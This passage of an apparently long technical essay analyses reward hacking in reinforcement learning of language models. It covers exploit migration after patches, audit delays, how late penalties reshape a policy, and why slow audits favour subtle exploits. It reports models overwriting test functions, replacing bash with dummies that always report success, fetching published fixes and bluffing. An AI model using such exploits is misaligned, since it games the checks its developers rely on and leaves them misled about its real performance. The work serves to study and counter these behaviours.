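The untrained model could already find more than half of the historical loopholes if it wrote enough plans. Training with patches added 7.5 percentage points on those loopholes and did worse than plain sampling on the fictional systems. The 61.25% figure therefore reflects the loopholes the model could already find more than those it discovered because a patch had closed the previous one. This still matters for migration, because a policy that can find many exploits can switch to another when one is patched.

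Longer runs give better evidence of what happens under repeated patching. The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five of the historical systems and counted between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each, an average of one new loophole every 1.5 to 8 iterations. New loopholes continued to accumulate until the end, but immediate patches made them less rewarding. The best score came at iteration 50 or earlier in all five systems, and in the final iteration no plan passed in four of them, while 17% passed in the fifth.

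The exploits also became subtler. Later plans were often old exploits reworded to sound more compliant, as in the simulations of drug patents and credit cards. The researchers attribute this to the patches, many of which targeted the visible way of earning points but left the underlying mechanism open. Some of the "distinct" loopholes may therefore be the same exploit in different forms, in which case the count of switches between exploits is too high. SocioHack tests fast patches of uneven quality, so it cannot show how a policy would respond if a human expert took longer and closed the whole mechanism.

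Larger penalties did not make up for this. The researchers multiplied the simulation's penalties for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. The policy took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones.

Migration is easier in this design than in ordinary training because the policy's instructions include every patch, and so list exactly which routes the rules now forbid. A coding policy that loses reward for an early exit gets no such list and has to learn by trial and error which exploits are penalized. New exploits might therefore appear more slowly in a coding run with equally fast penalties.

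### A rebound without any patch

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, studied a case in which nobody blocked or penalised anything. As in *From Rebound to Remedy*, models that could rewrite their own tests gave up an exploit that did not work and later returned with one that did (the rebound).

The experiment used two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on medium and hard programming problems. An attempt earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. Early rewrites of the tests failed because the models' own solutions could not pass them. The rebound began around step 25, after about fifteen steps of mostly honest attempts with little success. It occurred in all five runs of each model.

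Wu and Tang then looked for the cause by changing how much reward the models could earn honestly. When they swapped the hard problems for easy ones, Phi-4-mini-instruct continued to solve problems and never rebounded, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still rebounded. They also limited how many correct solutions could influence each update, from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to cheating sooner when the limit was lower.

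This suggests a cause of migration unrelated to auditors, namely that a policy is more likely to take up a new exploit when honest work earns too little reward. The OpenAI incident fits that explanation. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, 22% of the evaluation's 898, that no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR also found that many agents turned to cheating after being given an impossible task. Removing broken tasks might therefore reduce migration even if audits remained as slow.

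The same experiment shows how much an immediate penalty can reduce cheating. Wu and Tang measured how closely a model's internal activations resembled those for sentences about taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward of attempts that scored high on this measure before each update. In the better of two versions, the share of test attempts with cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini-instruct and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The remaining cheating may not be migration, because the measure may have missed some attempts.

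### What delay adds

If new exploits appear even when patches are immediate, or when there are no patches at all, delay cannot be the only cause of migration. A policy changes exploits when it can reach another one that earns more reward than the alternatives, which can happen without a slow auditor. In the Qwen3-Coder-Next run, for instance, agents found network routes to the answer even though the team had closed the obvious ones in advance.

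The longer detection takes, the more updates reward an exploit before it is patched. Suppose an exploit starts in 1% of attempts and each update raises its odds by 10%. (These figures are invented, and real growth is less regular.) The exploit appears in about 2.6% of attempts after 10 updates and in about 75% after 60. A patch at step 60 therefore removes the policy's main way of earning reward, when at step 10 it would have removed a rare behavior. The policy may move to another exploit in either case.

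Faster audits should therefore shorten how long each exploit lasts, but they may not reduce the number of different exploits. They could even increase it, because the sooner one exploit is patched, the sooner training can start to reinforce another. A team that judged its audits by the number of new exploits found each month might then conclude that faster audits had made things worse. The share of rewarded attempts that rely on an exploit would be a fairer measure, if the team could estimate it.

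The OpenAI timeline also shows that a delay can continue after someone notices the problem. Fifty-four days passed between the first message on 12 May and the shutdown of the server on 5 July. A team noticed the activity after about 14 days, so roughly three-quarters of the delay came after that. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But responders investigated an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and allowed the evaluation to continue.

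## Estimating whether audits can keep up

A team can make a rough forecast of whether audits will keep up by comparing the audit delay with the exploit's lifetime, the number of training steps during which the policy uses the exploit regularly. A verdict that takes 60 steps arrives early in the life of an exploit that lasts 1,000 steps, but too late for one that the policy drops after ten. The speed of spread also matters, because a verdict that still applies may arrive after the exploit has become dominant. The two formulas for this forecast are a simple illustrative model, not a published law.

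### Where the steps go

Suppose a run completes one step every half hour, day and night. Every five days the team draws 40 trajectories at random from those produced since the last draw. Four experts each read for five hours a day and need two hours per trajectory, so the four finish ten a day. The team releases all its verdicts together. These numbers are invented, but the five parts of the delay are general.

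| Part of the delay | What happens in the example | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to be sampled | Half the gap between draws, on average | 120 |
| Waiting in the queue | Four days for the whole sample, less the reading of one trajectory | 188 |
| Expert reading | Two hours | 4 |
| Agreement between experts | One day of second opinions and discussion | 48 |
| Applying the verdict | Three hours to write and test a new rule | 6 |
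| Total | | 366 |

Reading one trajectory takes only four of the 366 steps, but reading speed also determines the length of the queue. If each trajectory took one hour instead of two, the experts would finish the sample in two days and cut the delay by 96 steps. If the team draws trajectories faster than the experts can read them, both the queue and the delay grow with every round.

An easier improvement is to release each verdict as soon as it is ready. If a fifth of the trajectories use the same exploit, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten that experts read on the first day contains it. The team can then act on that exploit without waiting for the other thirty.

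Published review times for agent trajectories range from 20 minutes to about two hours. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked experienced data scientists to check errors that a model had already flagged, which took about 20 minutes per trajectory for customer-support tasks and 30 for coding tasks. They also cite a figure of about two hours for annotating an agent's attempt at a SWE-bench task, although an experienced engineer would need only about an hour to do the task itself. The flags probably explain much of the difference. However, the annotators did not read trajectories in which the model had flagged nothing, so they could have missed an exploit that the model failed to recognise.

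Further rounds of review add time. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, annotators recorded 850 trajectories by hand. The vendor reported 1.70 hours per trajectory for a first review, 0.25 for a check of the mistake category and 1.20 for a second-stage review, or 3.15 hours in total. The hours for the whole project, including the recording, rose from an estimated 1,960 to 6,077.5, partly because of extra passes to calibrate the work. These times are only a rough guide to how long an audit for cheating would take, because the reviewers were checking human recordings for a benchmark.

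Some verdicts may not need a second reader. In *Counsel*, three annotators labelled the same initial batch of 15 trajectories, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports a similar statistic, a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, for three software engineers who reviewed coding trajectories for reward hacks. The engineers rejected about 19% of the samples, more often when the type of hack was a matter of judgement. A team could reasonably act on one reader's verdict when the evidence is plain, such as a command that downloads the published fix, and use a second reader for doubtful cases.

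The number of training steps that pass in these hours depends on the run. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B for 200 steps in about three hours, or 54 seconds per step. That run would advance 133 steps during a two-hour reading, while a run with half-hour steps would advance four. Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained an early assistant at Anthropic on human preferences, worked on a longer cycle, updating their models with fresh feedback roughly once a week. A week is 336 steps at half an hour each, or about 11,200 at 54 seconds each.

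### How fast an exploit spreads

If a share s of trajectories uses an exploit, the odds of the exploit are s/(1 − s), which is 1/999 when s is 0.1% and 1 when s is 50%. Odds are more convenient here because they can keep growing by the same factor, while a share has to level off as it approaches 100%.

If each step multiplies the odds by g, then t steps multiply them by g^t. The exploit therefore grows from 0.1% to half of all trajectories when g^t = 999, which gives the take-over time:

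t = ln(999) / ln(g)

Since ln(999) is about 6.9 and ln(2) is about 0.69, take-over needs about 10 steps when g is 2. The last column of the table shows how far an exploit spreads during a 24-step audit delay if 1% of trajectories used it when the team drew its sample.

| Growth factor g | Steps from 0.1% to 50% | Share after 24 steps, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 1.5 | 17 | 99% |
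| 1.1 | 72 | 9% |
| 1.05 | 142 | 3% |
| 1.01 | 694 | 1.3% |

A constant g has some basis in theory. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training on group-relative advantages with a version of the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing types. In the simplest version of that equation, the odds between two behaviours with fixed rewards grow by a constant factor. But the paper's model predicts that learning is fastest when good and bad responses are about equally common, so the speed varies even in that model.

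Growth may start much more slowly than a constant g implies. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive the average push that a group of attempts gives to the log-odds of one of two competing answers. When the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, this push is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the share of attempts that give that answer. A group does not change the log-odds unless it contains both answers. If an answer's share is 0.1% and each group has sixteen attempts, only about one group in 63 contains that answer.

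The push is therefore about 250 times weaker at 0.1% than at 50%. If nothing else affected the odds, the climb from 0.1% to 1% would take about nine-tenths of the total takeover time. An exploit that spread this way would stay too rare to notice for a long time and then grow quickly, so the auditors would have less warning than the formula suggests.

How fast an exploit spreads also depends on p, the share of attempts that pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* models the log-odds of hacks against correct answers as changing at a rate that includes the factor p(1 − p). All else being equal, the balance therefore shifts slowly when nearly every attempt passes or nearly every attempt fails. Another term in the same equation grows with the share of passes that are already hacks, so an exploit can accelerate as it spreads. A team should therefore re-estimate g from recent steps rather than rely on a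 value measured early in the run.

### Measured speeds of spread

Wong and colleagues report the closest match to the take-over formula. Their model earned reward for solving programming problems, but it could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. Before training, it did so or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. In every run without a countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps.

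If hacks made up half of all attempts at that point, g was between 1.07 and 1.09. If many attempts failed and hacks made up only 20%, g was between 1.06 and 1.07. Either way, an expert who began a two-hour reading when training started would still be reading when the exploit took over.

*Countdown-Code* shows how much a model's earlier training affects how quickly it learns to hack. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained hacks. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose from nearly zero to peaks of 80 to 90%.

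The paper states that all models learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps, but in its results Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout and two smaller models stayed below 20%. It gives the starting rates only as "nearly zero", which is too imprecise to calculate g. In a separate test with a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, hacking began earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples contained hacks than when 5% did. This fits the formula, in which an exploit that starts at 1% instead of 0.1% needs a third fewer steps to reach half of all trajectories.

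Some models learn to exploit so slowly that a take-over time is hard to measure. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. That measure overstates the hacking, because many of the cases it counted were honest but faulty attempts that passed a weak test. EleutherAI does not give the number of steps.

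A different experiment by EleutherAI does give a curve. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits and measured how often it used types of exploit that were absent from those examples. The growth figures below are calculated from the published rates, and the step numbers are approximate because the article lists its checkpoints in two different ways.

| Training step | Exploit rate | Growth of the odds per step since the previous row |
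|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1% | |
| 44 | 6.6% | 10% |
| 76 | 35% | 7% |
| 100 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 228 | 61% | 0.5% |

The exploit rate was still 44% at step 100, although a projection that held g constant at its value between steps 25 and 44 would have predicted 50% by about step 71. Four generally more complicated types of exploit first appeared at step 25, at a rate of 0.1%, and reached 33% by step 76. An average across all exploits can therefore hide a new one that is spreading faster than the rest. These results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model directly copies examples of cheating, so the shape of the curve is more informative for reinforcement learning than its speed.

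An exploit that always works may still spread slowly if the policy already has others that earn full reward, because it then has little advantage over them. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large models on coding environments that allowed many different hacks. In a set of tasks designed to have no universal exploit, both models found one, replacing programs such as bash with dummies that always report success. It did not become the main exploit, though the researchers thought it might have in a longer run.

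### How many verdicts still apply

The other formula assumes that the policy has the same chance of dropping an exploit at every moment, however long the exploit has been in use. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution. If the mean lifetime is D steps and the audit delay is L steps, the share of exploits still in use when their verdicts arrive is exp(−L/D).

The table shows this calculation for a mean exploit lifetime of 8 steps. For comparison, the last column shows the result if every exploit lasted exactly 8 steps and the team sampled it at a random point in that period.

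| Audit delay L | Verdicts that still apply, exponential lifetimes | Verdicts that still apply, fixed lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 78% | 75% |
| 8 steps | 37% | 0% |
| 24 steps | 5% | 0% |

The shape of the distribution of exploit lifetimes makes little difference when the delay is short, but a great deal when it is long. With exponential lifetimes, a few exploits last far longer than average, and the verdicts that still apply after 8 or 24 steps are about these exploits.

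Those long-lived exploits also make D easy to overestimate, because an audit is more likely to catch an exploit that lasts longer. With exponential lifetimes, the exploits in use at a random moment have a mean total lifetime of 2D steps. A team that measured only the exploits its audits caught could therefore get a mean of 16 steps when the true mean was 8. It would then expect 61% of verdicts to apply after an 8-step delay, when only 37% would. Searching stored trajectories for exploits that appeared and disappeared between draws would reduce this error.

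The result also depends on what a verdict covers. A policy may run one particular Git command for 20 steps but fetch published fixes by some route for 500. With a delay of 60 steps, exp(−L/D) is 5% for a verdict against the command and 89% for a verdict against fetching the fix by any route. The broader verdict depends on the team's ability to recognise new routes, but it can prevent more staleness than faster reading would.

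A mean lifetime of 8 steps is an assumption, and none of these experiments measured how long exploits last when nobody acts against them. In *Countdown-Code*, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B was still using one main exploit, rewriting the test file, when training ended. The SocioHack simulations don't provide this measurement either, because the researchers patched each successful loophole at once. If nothing else removes an exploit, it is thus more likely to be in wide use than gone when a slow verdict arrives.

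Bottman and Oblomkov show that a policy can move away from a cheat that still earns reward. Their model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. A bluff, meaning a false claim that it did, always earned a reward of b. The correct answer earned r, but only if the model also supplied a valid certificate, which it did with probability p. At the start of training, the expected reward for the correct answer, pr, was 95% of b, so bluffing earned slightly more on average.

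Bluffing spread at first in all four runs. But training also improved the model's certificates, until honest answers earned more reward than bluffs. After 160 steps, the model gave the honest answer in 68 to 85% of the test cases where bluffing was possible. In control runs, the honest answer earned r with a fixed probability, so better certificates did not increase the reward, and honesty collapsed every time. The policy switched to honest work rather than to another exploit, so this is not exploit migration, but it shows that an exploit's lifetime can depend on how quickly the model learns the real task.

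### When the audits themselves change the lifetime

The most serious weakness of the exp(−L/D) formula is that it treats D as fixed, although audits are meant to shorten the life of exploits. A team that ignores this can mistake an effective audit programme for a failure.

Suppose exploits would last 100 steps on average if nobody intervened. The team samples each new exploit as soon as it appears and delivers the verdict 20 steps later, and every penalty ends the exploit immediately. About 82% of exploits are still in use when their verdicts arrive. But because no exploit survives beyond step 20, the observed mean lifetime is about 18 steps. If the team put that number into the formula, it would get 33% and wrongly conclude that two-thirds of its penalties were stale.

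Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, offers a remedy for this. The team adds up the number of steps each exploit was in use and divides the total by the number of exploits that ended without a verdict. With 100 exploits in this example, the total is about 1,813 steps and about 18 end without a verdict, which gives the correct mean of 100. If none have ended without a verdict, the team can tell that D is large but not how large.

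This correction recovers the lifetime an exploit would have without verdicts only if each verdict affects a single exploit. A penalty on one exploit may weaken similar exploits or leave more room for a competing one, so a faster audit could change D for exploits it has not yet reached. A single average also hides differences in reading time, and exploits that take experts longer to confirm stay rewarded for longer.

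An exploit that has disappeared may also come back. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that strongly forbade reward hacking. The hacking rate fell briefly and then rose again. A team that recorded the fall as the end of an exploit would underestimate its lifetime and dismiss a verdict that was about to become relevant again. It is safer to count an exploit as finished only after it has stayed rare for longer than one audit round.

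### When slow audits are enough

A slow audit can work if exploits last much longer than the delay. In the exponential model, about 78% of verdicts still apply when the delay is a quarter of the mean exploit lifetime. For 90% to apply, the delay can be at most about a tenth of the mean lifetime.

The exploit must also spread slowly enough for the team to catch it in time. A random sample of 40 trajectories has a 95% chance of containing an exploit only once about 7% of all trajectories use it. If g is 1.08, in the middle of the range estimated from Wong and colleagues, the exploit then takes only 33 more steps to reach 50%. If g is 1.01, it takes about 257, still less than the 366-step delay in the invented example. That team would have to shorten its delay even for a slowly spreading exploit, and could start by releasing verdicts one at a time.

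Fast automatic checks relax these conditions for the exploits they already cover. Some models also learn to exploit so slowly that even a long audit delay does little harm, as in EleutherAI's Qwen3 runs. But models from the same family learned to exploit a loophole within 100 steps in Wong and colleagues' experiments, so a team cannot assume from the choice of model alone that exploits will spread slowly.

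Developers can also pause training while experts audit a sample from the latest batch. This keeps the audit delay, measured in training steps, close to zero however many days the reading takes, but it leaves hardware idle or makes the run finish later. For a small run like the three-hour one by Wong and colleagues, it may be simpler to let training finish, audit the result and train again with the loophole closed. Both options become harder to justify as runs get longer and more expensive, so the team depends more on getting audit results back before the policy has changed.

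## What a late penalty does to the policy

A stale penalty changes almost no rewards when the team applies it to new attempts, because these hardly ever contain the abandoned exploit A. The team can instead apply it to the stored attempts in which experts found A, which may contain A thousands of times. Penalising those attempts can change the policy, though not always in the direction the team wants. The outcome depends largely on whether the update accounts for how rare A has become.

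### The update and the importance ratio

Policy-gradient methods change a policy in small steps. For each action in an attempt, the method computes how to adjust the model's parameters to make that action more probable. It moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, with larger moves for advantages of greater magnitude.

This calculation assumes that the current policy produced the attempt. If an older version did, the batch contains each action as often as the old policy chose it. The standard correction is the importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability of an action divided by its probability when the trajectory was produced:

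change in parameters = step size × importance ratio × advantage × ∇ log π(action)

Here π(action) is the action's current probability, and ∇ log π(action) is the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

Suppose the policy exited early in 60% of attempts at step 150 but only 1% at step 210. The ratio is 0.01/0.60, so each stored penalty gets one-sixtieth of its normal weight. These penalties apply to 60% of the stored attempts, so their combined effect equals that of a fresh batch in which 1% of attempts exit early. Correctly weighted penalties therefore have almost no effect once the policy has abandoned the exploit.

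Importance ratios can vary so widely that they make training noisy, which *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) mentions as a drawback of the correction. Developers therefore often limit extreme ratios or discard the actions that have them.

### How bounds on the ratio treat an old penalty

*MiMo-V2.6* describes one such rule. Xiaomi computed a ratio for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote, and left out of the update any token whose ratio fell outside set bounds, initially 0.2 and 5.0. The team used separate bounds for tokens with positive and negative advantages, and retuned them during the run according to the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability.

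If the early exit were a single token that once had a probability of 60%, the initial bounds would exclude it when its probability fell below 12%. If experts sampled the exploit when its probability was 1% and it has since risen to 60%, its ratio of 60 would exceed the upper bound, and the rule would discard the penalty on what has become the policy's main exploit.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, handles that case differently. According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), PPO drops a token only if the token's ratio has left the allowed window and the update would push the ratio further out. PPO would therefore ignore a penalty on an exploit that has become rare but keep one on an exploit that has spread. A team that plans to penalise stored trajectories should check which rule its software uses.

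A real exploit takes many tokens, and their ratios can differ. The policy may now rarely start the exit command but still finish it the same way when it does. Suppose the probability of the opening token has fallen from 60% to 1%, but the probability of the next token, given the opening, has only fallen from 95% to 93%. The MiMo rule would drop the opening token and keep the next one, whose ratio is 0.98. The late penalty would then discourage the policy from finishing a command it rarely starts. It would also penalize ordinary steps, such as reading the bug report, because the whole trajectory shares one advantage unless the team adjusts individual tokens.

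Other rules accept or reject a whole response. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards a response if the old and current policies differ too much at any token, so a change at one token can remove the entire penalty. According to *CARM* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 instead averages the log ratios across a response and applies a threshold only when the advantage is negative. In a 1,000-token response with one ratio of 1/60 and the rest equal to 1, the average corresponds to a ratio of 0.996, so this rule would probably keep the response. *CARM* also shows that high and low ratios can cancel, so the average ratio can equal 1 even when every token is out of bounds.

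Developers built these rules for lags much shorter than that of an expert audit. The MiMo run used a staleness setting of 4, and its grader corrected the rewards of confirmed hacks before the update. Applying its rule to a verdict that arrives sixty steps late is therefore an extrapolation.

### Three actions and one unweighted penalty

Some methods omit the importance ratio. A team could also omit it by accident if they relabelled old trajectories and trained on them as though they were new.

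Suppose the policy uses the abandoned exploit A in 1% of attempts, the current exploit B in 79%, and honest work C in 20%. A softmax policy gives each action a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

With a step size of one, a penalty of one unit on A raises every action's logit by that action's current probability and also lowers A's logit by 1. Adding x to a logit multiplies the action's weight by e^x, and dividing the weights by their new total, 1.989, turns them back into probabilities.

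| Action | Before | Change in logit | Multiplier | New weight | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, abandoned exploit | 1% | 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 | 0.372 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| B, current exploit | 79% | +0.79 | 2.203 | 1.741 | 87.5% |
| C, honest work | 20% | +0.20 | 1.221 | 0.244 | 12.3% |

The penalty reduces A, but A's share was only one percentage point to begin with. B gains 8.5 points, nearly all from honest work's share. The logits of B and C both rise, but B's rises almost four times as much because B is already more common. The odds of B against C therefore rise from about 4:1 to about 7:1.

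The same penalty would have helped if it had come while A was still the main exploit. With A at 79%, B at 1% and honest work (C) at 20%, it reduces A to 71.6% and raises C to 27.3%, while B barely changes. Weighting the late penalty by the importance ratio of one-sixtieth would have made it nearly harmless, leaving B at 79.2% and C at 19.8%.

One unit is a very large step for real training. A step a tenth as large would reduce honest work only from 20% to 19.1%. But small steps add up, and a stored batch from step 150 contains far more examples of A than a fresh batch would.

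The late penalty's one benefit is that A would take longer to come back. The penalty cuts A's odds to less than a fifth of their previous value. If A began to earn reward again and its odds grew by 10% per update, it would need about 18 updates to regain its former share.

### What research on negative updates has found

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this shift towards already likely outputs the squeezing effect. The three-action example is a small case of the model they analyse. They prove that a negative update always lowers the probability of the penalised option and raises that of whichever other option was most likely. The remaining options usually lose probability when one option dominates, and they tend to lose more when the penalised option was already rare, but neither effect is guaranteed.

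In a simulation with 50 options, Ren and Sutherland penalised an option with a probability of about 0.001%. The most likely option became much more likely, and every other option became less likely, including several that had been fairly likely. When they penalised the most likely option instead, the probability it lost went to the other likely options, and the rest hardly changed.

They found a similar pattern when they trained six language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The responses came from a fixed dataset, so the model itself might rarely have produced them. In one run, the log-likelihood of the model's most probable text rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, while nearly all the other responses they tracked became less likely. Even the preferred responses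 became less likely in many runs.

Ren and Sutherland tested the explanation by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer rare when the penalties began. This weakened the squeezing. After four epochs of DPO, two AI judges preferred the resulting model to the baseline in 69% and 60% of comparisons. The result supports their explanation, but using the same remedy here would mean reteaching the policy an abandoned exploit in order to penalize it.

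None of those experiments involved reinforcement learning or reward hacks. *SPS* (2026) describes the squeezing effect in reinforcement learning for language models, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives it for GRPO, the group-based method that Xiaomi used. In that derivation, an alternative token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability multiplied by the probability of the penalised token. The second factor comes from the importance ratio. A penalty weighted by this ratio therefore does less damage as the penalised token becomes rarer, whereas an unweighted penalty does more.

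Xiaomi reports that too much negative pressure can make entropy grow out of control, which seems to contradict the squeezing effect. Both can happen in the three-action example. A timely penalty on the most common action spreads probability more evenly and raises entropy, while a late penalty on a rare action concentrates probability and lowers entropy.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore weakens a penalty only when its target has become extremely unlikely. Ignoring all negative examples would discard the useful information that many other rejected responses still contain.

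#### Training on an older policy's failures

Arnal and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains, without importance ratios, on attempts from an older version of itself. They varied the baseline, which is the number subtracted from the reward to give the advantage. A lower baseline puts more weight on successes and less on failures. They argue that a low baseline is better because a model has little to learn from failures it would be unlikely to produce.

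In a theoretical analysis, a policy trained with a baseline below the old policy's mean reward improves and keeps many options. Once the baseline reaches that mean, the policy typically narrows to a single option, which may not be the best one.

They also trained Llama 8B on mathematics problems, replacing the policy that generated the attempts only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the baseline at the group mean collapsed. Training was more stable when they lowered the baseline by 0.1, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. These runs trained only on old attempts, so a few late penalties among mostly fresh data would probably do much less harm.

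Correcting old rewards carelessly could still move a run in the dangerous direction. In the earlier example of sixteen attempts, setting the three early exits to zero lowers the mean reward from 0.25 to 0.0625. If the team kept 0.25 as the baseline, the baseline would be four times the corrected mean. Recomputing it from the corrected rewards would remove the excess.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline further is equivalent to adding a term that makes the model imitate the older policy's responses, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same interpretation. This is a drawback if the stored attempts contain exploits that no expert has labelled, because the model would imitate those too.

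The benefit outside the original experiments is modest. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the method with GRPO on seven mathematics tests. The method averaged 48.4% against GRPO's 46.4%, but did worse on three of the tests. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* instead keeps importance weights but limits them differently for positive and negative examples.

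### When a penalty on A might also weaken B

In the three-action example, each action has its own logit, so A and B affect each other only because the probabilities must add up to one. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for both actions. If it represents the two exploits similarly, a penalty on A may lower B's logit too.

Ren and Sutherland found evidence that penalizing a response also lowers the probability of similar responses, though less strongly. During DPO, they tracked the probabilities of rephrased preferred and rejected responses that the model had not seen in training. Rephrasings of rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of preferred ones, although the rejected responses themselves fell fastest.

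Two exploits usually differ more than two phrasings of one answer, but they can share the reasoning that leads to them. One of Xiaomi's agents considered looking for a more recent fix before it installed a newer release of pytest. Another, reasoning in much the same way, decided that later versions of Sphinx had probably fixed the problem and listed the available releases. A late penalty on one of these trajectories would also fall on reasoning that the current policy still uses. The tokens in that reasoning could have ratios near 1, in which case they would fall within the bounds and be kept. The early exit and the rewritten test report probably have less in common.

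EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment gives some evidence that models connect different exploits, since training on examples of some types increased the use of others. It does not show that penalising one type reduces the others by a similar amount. The corrected preference reward model described earlier is evidence against broad generalisation, since the policy trained against it mostly found other exploits.

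A model may also group responses differently than an auditor would. Ren and Sutherland found that their model treated responses written by ChatGPT as very similar to one another regardless of meaning. A penalty on A could therefore spread to honest work that has the same style or uses the same tools.

Suppose the penalty in the example spreads from A to B, so that every unit taken directly from A's logit also takes k units from B's. Honest work then gains from the late penalty only if k is more than about 0.58. None of the work discussed here measures k for two reward hacks, and it would probably vary between pairs of exploits.

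A verdict can also help without any penalty on the old trajectory. The team can use the label to train a monitor or close an opening in the environment. These changes affect whatever the policy does next, so importance ratios from step 150 no longer matter. A fix for A stops B only if both use the same opening, and a monitor trained on A helps against B only if it detects B. Closing A's route still prevents the policy from returning to A later, and it does so without making B more likely.

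### How to tell squeezing from generalisation

A team could compare the two effects by making three copies of the model after it has moved from A to B. One copy would receive an unweighted late penalty on A, another would receive an equally strong penalty on a harmless action that is just as rare, and a control would receive neither. All three would otherwise train on the same data.

If squeezing dominates, both penalties should raise B by similar amounts. If the penalty on A generalises to B, B should fall, or at least rise less, in the copy that received that penalty. Repeating the test with closely related exploits, such as two ways of fetching a published fix, and then with unrelated ones would show how far the penalty generalises. Another copy, trained with the correct importance ratio, would show whether any useful generalisation remains after the weighting.

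The team should measure honest work as well as B, because a policy might drop both exploits and start using a third. Measuring honest work calls for blind expert audits of passing attempts, as with the Qwen monitor.

Another test takes less compute because it needs only one update. The team can apply the proposed penalty to a copy of the model, then compare the log-probabilities of stored examples of B and of honest work before and after the update. Ren and Sutherland used a similar method, tracking 500 examples every 25 updates. The team cannot predict the rest of the run from a single update, but if the log-probabilities rise for B and fall for honest work, they would have good reason to withhold the penalty.

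### Why a larger penalty does not repair a late one

Increasing the penalty may not make up for the delay. If a team applies a larger penalty to new attempts and none of them uses A, no reward changes. If the team applies it to a stored attempt but bounds exclude the relevant tokens, those tokens still contribute nothing.

When the importance ratio is one-sixtieth, making the penalty sixty times as large exactly cancels the correction. The result is the unweighted update that reduced honest work to 12.3%. Without the ratio, larger penalties make the outcome worse, as Ren and Sutherland's analysis also predicts for larger steps.

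| Unweighted penalty on A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| 1 unit | 0.2% | 87.5% | 12.3% |
| 2 units | 0.03% | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| 5 units | 0.0002% | 98.7% | 1.3% |

Even eliminating A could achieve very little. If the balance between B and C stayed the same, B, which still earns the full reward, would have 79.8% and honest work (C) 20.2%. Strong enough generalisation could improve on this, but a larger penalty would also increase any unwanted spread to honest work.

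## Why slow audits favour exploits that are hard to audit

An expert can confirm in minutes that an agent downloaded a published fix, but may need far longer to show that a plausible patch works only on the tested cases. Exploits that are hard to audit can therefore outlast the others even if the policy never hides anything. The way a team treats doubtful verdicts can also favour these exploits, as can penalties that teach the policy to cheat less visibly. A team that confuses these effects may choose the wrong remedy. For example, faster reading doesn't settle a verdict that remains doubtful after the audit.

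### Longer survival without concealment

Suppose a policy discovers plain exploits and subtle exploits equally often, one of each every ten steps. The audit team removes a plain exploit 2 steps after it appears and a subtle one after 18. In the long run, the average number in use is:

number in use = discovery rate × time in use

This gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 plain exploits and 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 subtle ones. Subtle exploits make up 90% of those in use, although the policy found the same number of each. The same relation, known in queueing theory as Little's law, explains why long-stay patients can fill most of a hospital's beds even when they are a minority of admissions.

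The imbalance in training is probably greater, because an exploit spreads while it remains in use. If every exploit starts in 0.1% of attempts and its odds grow by 10% per step, subtle exploits account for about 96% of the attempts that use either kind.

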